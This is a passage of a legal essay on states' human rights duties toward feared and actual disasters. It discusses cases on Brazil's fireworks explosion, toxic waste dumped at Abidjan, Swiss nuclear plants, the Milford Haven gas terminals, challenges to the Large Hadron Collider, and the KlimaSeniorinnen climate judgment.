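Brazil argued that it had reacted quickly after the disaster by establishing the owners' administrative responsibility and closing the factory. It also argued that the victims had gone to the international bodies before the Brazilian courts had finished. The Inter-American Court rejected the second argument because in 2006 Brazil's representative had told the Inter-American Commission, which screens complaints, that the government would not contest the case's admissibility.

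Brazil had accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction on 10 December 1998, the day before the explosion. The judges therefore used earlier events only as background, which might have made it hard to condemn Brazil for years of neglect. But the factory was still operating without inspection when it exploded, and Brazil lost. In its press release *Brazil is held responsible for 60 dead and six injured* (2020), the court said that Brazil was responsible for violating the rights of all 66 victims and for the suffering of 100 of their relatives.

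ESCR-Net, an international network of human rights groups, lists violations of the rights to life, safe working conditions and equality, and of children's rights. The finding on equality sets the case apart from the European ones. Most of the workers came from two poor districts, and the judges described the women in the trade as marginalised and without other work. This makes it hard to argue, as Turkey did in *Öneryıldız*, that the victims had chosen to put themselves in danger. If poverty leaves people unable to refuse dangerous work, the state has more reason to inspect it.

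Besides compensation, the Inter-American Court therefore ordered Brazil to inspect fireworks workshops regularly and to set up a development programme to give local people other ways to earn a living. A government could comply with an inspection order by closing the workshops, which would make people safer but leave many of them without an income. The development programme was a sensible response to that problem, although it is much harder to supervise than inspections.

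### The *Probo Koala* in Abidjan

The third case concerns waste that Trafigura, a multinational company and one of the world's largest oil traders, sent to West Africa. In *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme (LIDHO) and Others* (2023), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights records that on 19 August 2006 the cargo ship *Probo Koala*, chartered by Trafigura, docked at Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, with 528 cubic metres of highly toxic waste. Contractors tipped the waste at several sites in and around the city, none of which could treat chemical waste. Thousands of people went to health centres that day with nausea, headaches and nosebleeds. Ivorian authorities attributed seventeen deaths to gas from the waste, and hundreds of thousands of other people were affected.

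The warning signs in this case were in the arrangements for the waste. The authorities had allowed the ship into port, according to a statement republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *African Court on Human and Peoples’ Rights holds Côte d'Ivoire accountable* (2023). The local contractor, a company called Tommy, existed only to dispose of this cargo and had obtained its official permit just weeks earlier. Côte d'Ivoire also had a 1988 law against toxic industrial waste. If officials had looked into Tommy's experience or asked where it planned to take the waste, they would have had ample reason to stop the unloading.

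The state acted quickly at first, opening investigations within days, suspending senior officials and beginning to clean up the sites. In September 2006 it arrested three Trafigura executives. On 13 February 2007 it signed an agreement under which Trafigura would pay 95 billion CFA francs (about €145 million), with 73 billion to compensate the state and the victims and the rest for the clean-up. The state permanently gave up any claims against the company in return, and the executives were freed the next day.

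Ivorian prosecutors put twelve people on trial the following year. The criminal court sentenced the head of Tommy to twenty years in prison and an employee of a shipping agency to five, and acquitted the state's officials. In 2010 a civil court ordered Trafigura and a subsidiary to compensate the families of seven people who had died. An appeal court overturned this order, reasoning that the settlement required the state to pay all such claims. The Supreme Court made the companies liable again but awarded only 50 million CFA francs (about €76,000). It rejected the claims of four other families because they had not proved that the waste caused the deaths. Amnesty International's *Cote d’Ivoire* (2024) says that only a handful of families received compensation.

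Three human rights organisations, which were not victims themselves, took the case to the African Court in 2016. Côte d'Ivoire objected that they had no interest in the case and had not identified the victims. It also argued that the African Court could not judge the dumping because it happened before 2013, when the state agreed to let individuals and organisations bring complaints. The African Court rejected these objections and heard the organisations on behalf of a large group of victims. The Strasbourg Court later refused to do the same for the associations near Naples.

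The African Court found violations of the rights to life, health and a satisfactory environment. It treated the government's failure to control the companies as a violation by the state. It also remarked that companies, especially multinationals, share the responsibility to respect international law, but it can rule only against states.

Tchikaya (2023), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya*, considered the state's liability "not well established" and saw weaknesses in the link between the state and the wrongful act. He attributed the damage to Trafigura and described the state's obligations as residual. Trafigura's waste did do the damage, but paragraph 7 of General Comment 36 expressly states that the duty to protect life applies even when a private company's conduct is not attributable to the state. The applicants had relied on Article 6 of the Covenant as well as the African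 Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The state is responsible for its own failure to prevent the harm. It would have had a stronger defence if it had shown that Trafigura deceived careful officials about the waste.

FIDH's *Ivory Coast*, a statement by one of the three organisations, describes the decision as centred on reparations. The African Court ordered the state to open a new investigation, provide medical care for the victims and set up a compensation fund for them, financed from Trafigura's payment. It also required legal reforms to prevent the import and dumping of hazardous waste. FIDH's president, Alice Mogwe, hoped the ruling would discourage governments from signing settlements that keep victims out of court. A government can settle its own claims against a company, but it still owes the victims an investigation and a remedy. In April 2020, while the case was pending, Côte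 d'Ivoire withdrew its consent to complaints from individuals and organisations. The withdrawal took effect a year later and did not stop this case, but victims and organisations can no longer take new complaints against the country directly to the African Court.

### Responsibility for private companies

In *Öneryıldız*, the Court thought Turkey had a special reason to protect the neighbours because the city council operated the rubbish tip. In these three cases, private parties sprayed the soybeans, made the fireworks and dumped the waste, yet all three states lost. This largely confirms Xenos's view that a violation does not require public ownership.

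Each state had some connection with the danger. Paraguay had settled the families on the land, Brazil had licensed the factory and Côte d'Ivoire had let the ship into port. Most large industries have similar links to government through permits, premises or imports. Such links are less common in software, where a company can often release a product without government permission. Where they are missing, a lawyer arguing from these cases would have to rely more on the state's general power to regulate companies in its territory.

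Paraguay's environment ministry said it lacked resources, and the Committee treated that statement as part of an admission of responsibility. Paraguay never argued that enforcing the buffer zones would be a disproportionate burden. That would have been hard to argue, since measuring the distance between a field and a house costs very little. Inspecting an industry that requires rare expertise would cost more, so the limit in paragraph 21 would matter more. Even then, a government that had not tried to hire experts or charge companies for inspections would struggle to show that the burden was too great.

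The prosecutions in Paraguay and Côte d'Ivoire were also both flawed because the defendants were less powerful than those who profited most. Paraguay charged smallholders, while Côte d'Ivoire convicted a contractor and a shipping agency's employee after letting Trafigura's executives leave. Neither country convicted any of its own officials. General Comment 36 requires a criminal investigation in most cases of unlawful death and says the investigation should consider the responsibility of superior officials. It does not say when a regulator's failure to inspect becomes a crime, which *Öneryıldız* also left uncertain.

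In all three countries, companies broke existing rules, and the state's main failure was not enforcing them. The judges could compare what officials had done with each country's own laws on buffer zones, explosives and toxic waste. They would have no similar standard for a government that had never passed such laws. Paragraph 18 still requires that government to legislate against foreseeable threats, and it would be perverse if a state could avoid responsibility by having no rules to enforce. But the complainant would have to persuade the judges that particular rules were necessary, and the state would find it easier to argue that it could reasonably have chosen different ones.

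## Complaints about disasters that had not happened

The successful applicants in the Naples case did not have to prove that they were ill, but they had lived among smoke and buried waste for years. People who fear an accident at a nuclear power station have not yet come into contact with the danger. They may not survive to complain if they wait for the accident, but to complain beforehand they have to persuade judges that an event which may never happen already affects them personally.

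### Neighbours of a nuclear power station

The Mühleberg nuclear power station, near Bern, Switzerland, had been running since 1971. In November 1990 its operator asked the government for an unlimited extension of its licence and permission to raise output by 10%. More than 28,000 people objected, 21,000 of them from Germany and Austria. Ten of the objectors lived in villages four or five kilometres from the plant, inside the innermost emergency zone. They submitted expert opinions and argued that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects, which made an accident more likely than usual. They wanted the plant closed permanently.

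The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided on the objections itself, and no court could review its decision. It conceded that power stations built twenty years earlier no longer met current technical standards, but thought modernisation could keep them safe. It also rejected a claim under the constitutional right to life, because Swiss case-law at the time recognised only deliberate infringements of that right. In December 1992 it extended the licence by ten years and allowed the extra output.

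In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the neighbours complained that no independent tribunal had examined their objections to the plant. They relied mainly on Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing in disputes over civil rights (Article 6 of the Covenant, by contrast, protects the right to life). They did not ask for a ruling that the plant threatened their lives, so the case is only indirect authority on Article 2 of the Convention. But to decide whether they had a right to a hearing, the judges had to consider how closely the plant's condition affected the neighbours' safety.

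Switzerland first argued that the neighbours were not victims, because the consequences they feared were too remote. The Court unanimously disagreed. It said that a person can be a victim without having suffered damage, and noted that the Federal Council had accepted the neighbours' objections for consideration. The majority then rejected the complaint, by twelve votes to eight, for much the same reason that Switzerland had given. It held in paragraph 40 that the neighbours had not proved that they personally faced a serious danger that was also "specific and, above all, imminent". It therefore found that the effect of any safety measures the government might have ordered was hypothetical, and that the link between the government's decision and the neighbours' rights was too tenuous for Article 6 to apply.

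This reasoning is circular, because the neighbours had to prove the danger before they could get a hearing on whether it existed. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti made this criticism in a dissent that six other judges joined. He thought a genuine dispute and some likelihood of risk and damage should have been enough, and he asked whether residents would "first have to be irradiated" before they could use a legal remedy. He also quoted the applicants' evidence that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to people in the innermost zone, but planned to distribute them further away only after an accident.

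The tablets are good evidence that the danger was specific, since the authorities knew who would have the least time to escape, but not that an accident was likely or close. The majority could also point out that several official bodies had studied the plant and reported on its safety. But those reports would have been a reason for a Swiss judge to rule against the neighbours, who were asking only for a judge to hear their case. The majority dismissed in a single sentence the neighbours' complaint that they had no remedy for violations of Articles 2 and 8.

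The Court took the same approach in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), about another Swiss nuclear plant. According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, the judges saw no material difference between these neighbours and those in the earlier case. They were also wary of applicants who seemed to be contesting nuclear energy itself, or who wanted courts rather than the government to make the final decision on individual plants. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to someone who accepts nuclear power and says one reactor has a dangerous defect.

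### Gas tankers at Milford Haven

The European Court of Human Rights was much more willing to consider a feared accident in *Case of Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012). Starting in 2003, the British authorities approved two liquefied natural gas terminals at Milford Haven, a Welsh harbour with about 10,700 ship movements a year. Tankers carry the gas as an extremely cold liquid. If a collision broke open a tanker's hull, the liquid would evaporate into a cloud that could drift over land and catch fire.

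Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile lived in the town and belonged to a group of about fifteen residents who opposed the terminals. They accepted that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had properly assessed the risk of a leak on shore. Their complaint was about the risks from tankers approaching or moored at the jetty, which the HSE said it did not have to assess. That left the port authority to assess them. The applicants said the authority had a commercial interest in the harbour and had never published a full estimate of what a leak from a tanker would do.

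The government replied that an accident was extremely unlikely. It relied on *Asselbourg v. Luxembourg* (1999), which requires applicants who complain of future harm to make a detailed and arguable case that the authorities' inadequate precautions make the harm probable enough to count as a violation. The applicants answered that they could not state the probability because the authorities had not worked it out, and that a right that applied only after the explosion would have little point.

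The Court accepted that the complaint fell within the Convention, relying on the fact that British law treated the terminals as dangerous. They needed environmental impact assessments and a special consent for hazardous substances, and they belonged to the most strictly regulated class of industrial sites. The HSE had also found in 2003 that gas from a tanker at the jetty could engulf the densely populated parts of the town. In the same report, the HSE described its analysis as incomplete and said that nobody could judge how significant the risk was without a figure for how often such leaks occur. The judges therefore had evidence of how bad an accident could be but almost none of how likely it was, and they did not ask the applicants for more. They did not mention *Balmer-Schafroth* at this point.

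However, the Court examined the case only under Article 8, on private life and the home, although the applicants had also relied on Article 2, on the right to life. It did not decide whether the possibility of a gas explosion engages Article 2. The Court's environmental guide suggests one explanation when it says that Article 8 may apply where nobody has established that a risk was lethal. Its example is *Brincat v. Malta* (2014), in which the Court applied Article 8 to workers who had breathed asbestos but had not developed a life-threatening disease. That explanation fits Milford Haven badly, because the doubt there was about whether a burning gas cloud would form over the town, and such a cloud would obviously kill people.

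Hardy and Maile still lost. The Court first considered the regulatory framework and found it "coherent and comprehensive". Besides the planning rules and the consent for hazardous substances, operators had to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, tankers needed safety certificates, and the port authority could control when tankers entered and how many tugs and pilots they used. The port's pilots had trained on a simulator in various winds and tides. Several bodies shared the work at Milford Haven, but each could say what it had done, whereas in the Vladivostok flood case nobody could say for certain which authority was responsible for the river.

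The Court was less demanding about the quality of the risk assessment. An expert for the applicants had found gaps in it and said that nobody had brought the information together into a clear analysis. The judges replied that the applicants had not submitted his report to the British courts, and that his was one view on a question that experts could disagree about. The applicants also cited guidance from an industry body, the Society of International Gas Tanker and Terminal Operators, that recommends a numerical risk study covering the tankers' route through the port. The Court noted that this guidance was not binding and that the society itself was satisfied with the port authority's work, as far as it knew.

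An English appeal judge wrongly believed that the HSE's assessment covered a major leak from a moored tanker. He later said the mistake did not affect his conclusion that the assessments were adequate, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this. It held that a state can decide without "comprehensive and measurable data" on every aspect of a project, and it checked only whether the authorities had made a manifest error in balancing the competing interests.

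The applicants also complained that the authorities had kept information from them. The Information Commissioner, who enforces access to official documents in the United Kingdom, had ordered the port authority to release two reports, but they were heavily redacted. The Court found no violation because much other information was public and the applicants had not gone back to the Commissioner about the redactions.

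The judgment makes complaints about a recognised industrial hazard fairly easy to bring but hard to win. The government must show that it has a working system of regulation and that its agencies seriously studied the danger, but not that the danger is small. A government that had no licensing system and had commissioned no studies could not rely on *Hardy and Maile*. But its residents might find it harder to get their complaint heard, because they would have no official documents identifying the danger. The Court recognised this problem to some extent in *Tătar*, the Romanian gold-plant case, where an earlier spill made up for the lack of an official document stating the degree of risk.

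### Waste, nuclear tests and maize before the Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee dealt with feared disasters earlier than the European Court of Human Rights did. In *E.H.P. v. Canada*, decided in 1982, a resident of Port Hope, Ontario, complained on behalf of herself, other residents and future generations about some 200,000 tons of radioactive waste in and around the town. The Committee said that the complaint raised serious issues about the state's duty to protect life, but rejected it because the residents had not first used the remedies available in Canada. It treated the reference to future generations as a way of stressing the matter's importance, and so did not decide whether people not yet born can be victims.

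In *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996), two residents of French Polynesia objected to the underground nuclear tests that France had resumed in 1995. The Committee required them to show that the tests had already affected their rights or were about to do so, and held that they had shown neither. They also argued that more explosions would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. The Committee replied that scientists disagreed strongly about this and that it could not determine who was right. It nevertheless repeated its earlier view that nuclear weapons, including their testing, are among the greatest threats to life that humanity faces. The European Commission of Human Rights had rejected a similar complaint about the tests, *Tauira v. France*, in December 1995.

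The third complainant, André Brun, was a French activist convicted of helping to destroy a field of genetically modified maize. He claimed that growing such crops in the open threatened his life and health. In *Brun v. France* (2006), the Committee found no actual or imminent threat to his right to life, and said that nobody may use the complaints procedure to challenge a law or practice in the abstract.

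These decisions limit the practical value of General Comment 36. Under the comment, a state's duty extends to threats that are not yet imminent, but a person who complains must still show an actual or imminent effect on his or her own rights. The villagers in Paraguay easily met this requirement because the pesticides had already made them ill. A state could therefore breach its duty for years before anyone could complain to the Committee.

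### The collider and the end of the world

In August 2008 a group of researchers asked the Strasbourg Court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reports that the group, which included the German biochemist Otto Rössler, feared the experiment would create black holes that could suck up the Earth. They argued that CERN's risk analysis did not follow standard rules.

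The group asked for interim measures, which are urgent orders that the Court can make when an applicant faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm. According to the blog Science 2.0, the complaint was against CERN and its twenty member countries, and the Court refused the request on 29 August, three days after receiving it. CERN was due to start the machine on 10 September. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* noted that the Court had yet to rule on the claim that the experiment violated the right to life. The Court did not normally explain such refusals then, so this one is poor evidence of how probable a disaster has to be for the Court to act.

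Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did explain its reasoning when it considered a complaint from a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). She thought that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for a rule limiting collisions to energies that older machines had already reached without harm. Two lower courts had refused to order this, and she argued that their refusals violated her right to life under the German constitution.

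Physicists did take seriously a theory on which the collider might produce miniature black holes. Most of them thought it uncertain that any would appear, and expected any that did to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Anyone who doubted Hawking's prediction still had to answer two other arguments, which apply even if the black holes are stable. Cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere without harming the Earth. Certain very dense stars also exist, which would be impossible if miniature black holes could destroy them.

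The judges accepted in principle that the greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act (paragraph 12). If many people could suffer serious harm, an early sign that the danger is developing may be enough to require action. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions, current science and technology must practically rule that outcome out. In paragraph 13 they added that the state must take precautions against a catastrophe if scientists are discussing an intelligible way it could happen, or if experts cannot completely exclude one. If the state is itself taking part in the activity, it must stop.

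The woman lost despite these principles because she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...", in the English translation quoted in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). She had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The judges said that someone who doubts established science must at least engage with the evidence against the doubt. Telling the government to prove the warning wrong does not meet this requirement.

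The Bundesverfassungsgericht also held in paragraph 26 that even a complainant who alleges that the Earth could be destroyed must give a coherent explanation. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could block any experiment by inventing a disaster, and officials could not tell a relevant warning from a mere prophecy. They contrasted the case with their earlier decisions on nuclear power, where everyone agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material and disputed only whether engineers could control it, whereas the existence of any danger from the collider was itself disputed.

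The distinction is sensible, but the court relied heavily on the government's judgment. It said that the government must consider all defensible scientific views but need not follow every one, and that courts cannot settle scientific controversies themselves. It did not discuss the possibility that the people who best understand a new experiment may also be those who most want to carry it out. The same problem arose at Milford Haven, where the port authority both assessed the tankers and stood to gain business from them. The problem was less serious for the collider, because any physicist could check the arguments from cosmic rays and stars.

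The enormous potential harm helped the complainant in one way. Although she had lost only her request for an urgent order, the judges did not require her to wait for a full trial first, because the machine would probably reach the energy she feared before the trial ended and, if she was right, her rights would be permanently lost. They did not decide whether Germany has a duty to protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs.

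### Size and probability

Of these decisions, only the German ruling openly lowers the required probability as the possible harm grows. It gives no formula, and a simple calculation suggests why the judges needed a further requirement. Suppose a 1% chance of killing 100 people, or one expected death, was enough to oblige a state to act. If the required probability fell in exact proportion to the number of possible deaths, the state would also have to act on a one-in-eight-billion chance of a disaster that could kill all eight billion people. Nobody could show that a new and untested theory was less likely than that. By first asking for a coherent explanation, the court avoids assigning a probability to claims that nobody can test.

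The majority in *Balmer-Schafroth* made no such allowance, although a nuclear accident could harm people across several countries. The Committee did not lower its requirements in *Bordes and Temeharo* either, even though it regarded nuclear weapons as among the greatest threats to humanity. This may be partly because a human rights complaint concerns the individual's own rights. A woman with a one in a million chance of dying in a local explosion is in as much danger as a woman with the same chance of dying along with everyone else, so the number of other people who would die doesn't help either of them qualify as a victim.

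The size of a possible disaster should still affect what the state has to do. *Öneryıldız* requires rules that suit the level of risk, so a government could hardly justify inspecting a munitions factory the same way as a bakery. The possible scale of harm is therefore a better argument for stricter regulation than for allowing a particular person to complain.

Among the Strasbourg cases, *Hardy and Maile* comes closest to an exception. The court examined the applicants' complaint in full without any estimate of how likely a collision was, and an important reason was the scale of a possible fire. But the court did not say that applicants need less proof when the possible disaster is bigger, and it would probably have done the same for a smaller gas store beside a single street.

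Unlike most of the other complainants, the Milford Haven residents had an undisputed explanation of how the accident would harm them, and a public authority had put it in writing. Everybody knew that natural gas burns and that the cloud could reach the town. Scientists disputed whether the atolls would crack, and most rejected the idea that the collider could destroy the Earth. The Port Hope complaint also concerned a danger that plainly existed, and it failed only because the residents had not gone to the Canadian courts. *Balmer-Schafroth* fits this pattern least well, because the neighbours lived close to a hazard that the authorities recognised and still could not get a hearing. The best explanation is that the Court was applying a stricter test for access to a tribunal, at a time when it had decided few cases about environmental risk.

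Many feared disasters would fall between the gas tanker and black hole cases, because a substantial number of experts take them seriously and others do not. The German principles would help someone complaining about such a disaster, including one caused by advanced AI, more than the Committee's approach in *Bordes and Temeharo*. The few scientists who warned about the collider claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. If a large part of a scientific field set out in detail how a catastrophe could happen, a German court would find it much harder to treat the warning as a mere prophecy. But the complainant would still have to show that the government had taken no protective measures, or only wholly inadequate ones. A government that had commissioned a serious expert assessment and acted on it would usually win.

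## Climate change cases: risk spread over everyone

Greenhouse gases come from almost every country and industry, and the heatwaves, floods and storms that follow can kill people anywhere. People threatened by climate change therefore cannot point to a single nearby source of danger, as the residents of Milford Haven could with the jetty where a tanker might leak. Complainants in climate cases have mostly failed to establish a violation of the right to life, even when judges accepted the science and criticised the government.

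### Heatwaves and the Swiss association

The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association that campaigns for lower emissions and takes legal action for its members, more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland whose average age is 73. Four of them applied alongside it and described how heatwaves affected them. Ruth Schaub, born in 1931 and fitted with a pacemaker, had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015. She died during the proceedings, and her son continued her complaint. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had a heart condition and spent very hot days at home with the blinds down. Heat made Bruna Molinari's asthma and chronic lung disease worse. Marie Budry said heatwaves took away all her energy, but she had never seen a doctor about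 them.

In November 2016 the applicants asked the Swiss authorities to cut domestic emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The authorities rejected the request because they thought the applicants lacked standing, and two courts agreed. The Federal Supreme Court reasoned that there was still some time to prevent dangerous warming. All seventeen judges in Strasbourg held that Switzerland had violated Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair hearing, because its courts had not seriously engaged with the association's case or the scientific evidence. Neighbours of the Mühleberg nuclear plant had lost a similar argument against Switzerland in 1997.

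### Why four women failed and their association succeeded

The Court explained in paragraphs 415 to 419 why its earlier environmental cases offered limited help. In those cases the harm came from a specific source, so judges could identify the people exposed to it and the measures that might have protected them. Greenhouse gases come from industry, transport, housing and farming, and most of these activities are not dangerous in themselves. Carbon dioxide isn't toxic at ordinary concentrations, but it harms people through a long chain in which warming makes extreme weather more likely and that weather causes fires, floods or deadly heat.

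This created a problem with victim status. In some cases the Court accepts a complaint from anyone who belongs to a class of people at risk from a general measure. It refused to do so here because the class could include "virtually anybody". The judges worried that broad access would let people use the courts to change general climate policy, but also that a very narrow test would leave people with no remedy for obvious government failures.

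The Court therefore set two conditions for individual applicants in paragraph 487. The applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change, and there must be a pressing need to protect that person because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The Court called this threshold "especially high". In applying it, the Court considers how likely and how distant the effects are, how long they last and how vulnerable the applicant is.

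The Court unanimously held that none of the four women had victim status. It accepted that older women are particularly susceptible to heat and that heatwaves had affected the applicants' quality of life. But it did not think that any of them had a critical medical condition that they could not manage with the measures available in Switzerland or with reasonable precautions of their own. This reasoning disadvantages people like Volkoff Peschon, because a woman who stays indoors to avoid the heat weakens her own complaint. It also makes victim status harder to obtain in a rich country that can help its residents cope with the heat, even if that country does little about its emissions.

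The association succeeded under a separate test. According to paragraph 502, an association can bring a climate case if it meets three conditions:

- it is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there;
- its statutes give it the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, which may include defending them against climate change;
- it is genuinely qualified to represent people in that country whose lives, health or well-being are under threat.

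An association does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as a victim. The association in this case could therefore bring a complaint about the effects of heat on older women, although the Court had just rejected four older women's complaints about the same thing.

There is a reasonable case for this result, odd as it looks. Climate cases are expensive and complex, and one ruling affects an entire population, so a single representative body is a more suitable applicant than thousands of individuals. The Court also pointed out that future generations will bear the worst consequences and have no say in today's decisions. It treated the danger that governments will put short-term interests first as a further reason for judicial review, but it gave people not yet born no rights under the Convention, which protects only those now alive. These arguments would apply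 to some other dangers too, but in the Naples case the Court confined the exception to climate change.

### The right to life left undecided

The association relied on both Article 2 and Article 8. The Court found a violation of Article 8 alone, by sixteen votes to one. It held that Article 8 entitles people to effective state protection against serious harm to their lives, health or general well-being from climate change. All the judges agreed that they did not need to decide whether Article 2 applied.

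The Court nonetheless gave some guidance on Article 2 in paragraphs 507 to 513. It thought that complaints about climate policy fit best among its cases on activities that can by their very nature endanger life, along with those on rubbish tips and reservoirs. The applicants had submitted strong evidence that climate change increases deaths, especially among vulnerable people, and no government had given the Court reason to doubt it. For Article 2 to apply, somebody must face a real and imminent risk, because the article does not protect the population in the abstract from every possible kind of climate harm. The Court said that judges should apply this test in light of the grave danger that the effects of climate change will become inevitable and irreversible. For an individual who met the conditions for victim status, a serious risk of a significant decline in life expectancy should also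 be enough for Article 2 to apply.

This makes the right to life depend on the same conditions that the four women had failed to meet. The Court then remarked in paragraph 536 that it was "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had consequences serious enough for Article 2 to apply, and said no more about it. *KlimaSeniorinnen* therefore neither establishes nor rules out that weak climate policy violates the right to life.

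The Court played down the choice between Article 2 and Article 8, saying that the principles under both are largely the same. Corina Heri disagrees in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (2025), a commentary on the Naples judgment. She argues that the two rights are not interchangeable, because Article 8 expressly allows governments to limit the right and usually leaves them a wide margin of appreciation, while a violation of Article 2 is particularly grave. She contrasts the judges' caution about climate change with the Naples case, where the Court started with Article 2 and did not restrict victim status in the same way. She attributes the difference more to political sensitivity than to principle, since toxic waste and carbon dioxide both come from many sources and harm people over a wide area.

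She is right that the two kinds of pollution have much in common. But the residents near Naples had lived for years in places the state itself had listed as contaminated, and they could show that the danger had reached them without relying on a long chain of effects. A fairer criticism is that the Court could have examined Article 2 through the association, which did not have to meet the strict test for individuals.

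At least one national court had already gone further. In the 2019 *Urgenda* case, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that Articles 2 and 8 together required the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It accepted that a risk can be immediate even if it will take decades to materialise, if it directly threatens the people concerned. The Strasbourg court did not adopt this reasoning.

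### What a state's climate law must contain

In *Budayeva* and the other disaster cases, the Court treated the margin of appreciation as a single allowance whose width depended on the hazard. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it divided the margin in two. A state has little discretion over whether to combat climate change and what overall targets to set, but wide discretion over how to reach them. It can choose between a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating, for example.

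The Court justified the smaller margin over targets by the gravity of the threat, the general consensus about what is at stake, and the states' own commitments to carbon neutrality. The last reason is probably the most important for a court that worries about replacing democratic decisions with its own, because a government that has promised to reach a goal has little basis for objecting that judges imposed it. Where states have made no such promises, a court would have to rely more on the gravity of the threat.

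Each state must aim to reach net neutrality, the point at which it adds no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes, within about three decades. Paragraph 550 lists what the European Court of Human Rights will examine. The authorities must have had due regard to the need to:

1. set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, and a carbon budget (the total amount the country may still emit before then) or an equivalent measure of future emissions;
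2. set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or in some other way, that are capable in principle of meeting the overall goal;
3. provide evidence that they have met the targets or are in the process of doing so;
4. keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
5. act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner, when they draft and carry out the necessary laws and measures.

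The timetable and targets should be part of binding national law. The state must also take measures to protect people from the most severe or imminent effects, publish the information behind its policies, and have a procedure for considering the public's views. The Court assesses these efforts as a whole, so a weakness on one point is not necessarily a violation.

Switzerland failed on several of them. A 2011 law required it to cut emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, although the government had reported in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. Switzerland missed even the lower target, since its emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. In June 2021 voters rejected a bill that would have required a 50% cut by 2030. Parliament then passed a temporary measure that ran until 2024. In 2022 it adopted a Climate Act with a net-zero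 target for 2050, but the Act's intermediate targets began only in 2031, so nothing covered 2025 to 2030. The government was to propose concrete measures "in good time", which the Court did not think was enough.

The Court held Switzerland responsible for the gap in its climate law even though the government had proposed a bill and voters had rejected it in a referendum. According to the government, voters had rejected the proposed means of reducing emissions, not the goal. The Court found that the gap existed regardless of how the country organised its legislation. This is consistent with the rest of international law, under which a state can't rely on its internal arrangements to escape its obligations.

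Switzerland also had no carbon budget, and the government argued that there was no established method for calculating one. The association had estimated one by dividing the remaining global budget equally per person. It calculated that Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and would use this up by around 2034 under current plans. The Court was not convinced that a regulatory framework could be effective if the state had not put a figure on its emissions. It noted that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected the argument that a national budget was impossible to determine.

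The Court did not adopt the association's figure or say how states should divide the global budget. A government could therefore choose a method that gives its country a generous share. The requirement is still useful, because others can check a country's targets against a published figure, and a government that chose an unreasonable method would have to defend it. The Court also declined to specify how Switzerland should comply with the judgment, and left supervision to the Committee of Ministers.

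### Judge Eicke's objections

Judge Tim Eicke, elected for the United Kingdom, cast the only vote against the finding under Article 8. He objected to the role the Court had given itself, but he shared the majority's view of how dangerous and urgent climate change is. He also agreed that Switzerland had violated the right to a hearing, though for different reasons.

Eicke accepted that judges may interpret the Convention in light of changing conditions, but he thought the majority had gone well beyond what international law allows. In his view, it had expanded victim status unnecessarily and had created a right to protection from climate change, and a matching duty on states, that have no basis in the Convention. He pointed out that governments had never accepted the Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's repeated proposals to give the Court express power over environmental rights. This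 is a serious argument, because states that declined to give the Court this power would not expect it to decide that it already had it.

His claim about the text is less persuasive. The Court had required states to regulate pollution under Article 8 for decades, even though its text does not mention factories or airports, just as it does not mention the climate. The special standing for associations and the detailed list of requirements were new, and his criticism is strongest against these.

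Eicke also asked whether the Court's intervention might hinder the fight against climate change. The Paris Agreement lets each country determine its own measures, relies on mutual trust, and includes large emitters, such as the United States, China and India, over which the Court has no power. He also doubted whether the Court could handle such complicated scientific evidence. That difficulty was smaller in this case than he suggested, because no government disputed the main findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for the world's governments, and Switzerland had admitted missing its own target. A case in which experts disagreed about the danger itself would be a much harder test of the Court's abilities.

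### Causation when every country contributes

Switzerland argued that it was responsible for only a small part of global emissions and could not do much about climate change alone. To answer this, the Court distinguished four questions about causation:

- whether greenhouse gas emissions cause climate change;
- whether climate change affects people's enjoyment of their rights;
- whether there is a link between a state's conduct and the harm or risk to the person complaining;
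- how far one state can be responsible when many have contributed.

The first two were mostly matters of scientific evidence. The Court relied heavily on the IPCC's reports and took four points as established: human activity is changing the climate, this seriously threatens human rights, states know about the threat and can take effective measures, and current global efforts are not enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. It could do so because neither Switzerland nor the eight governments that intervened had challenged the IPCC's findings.

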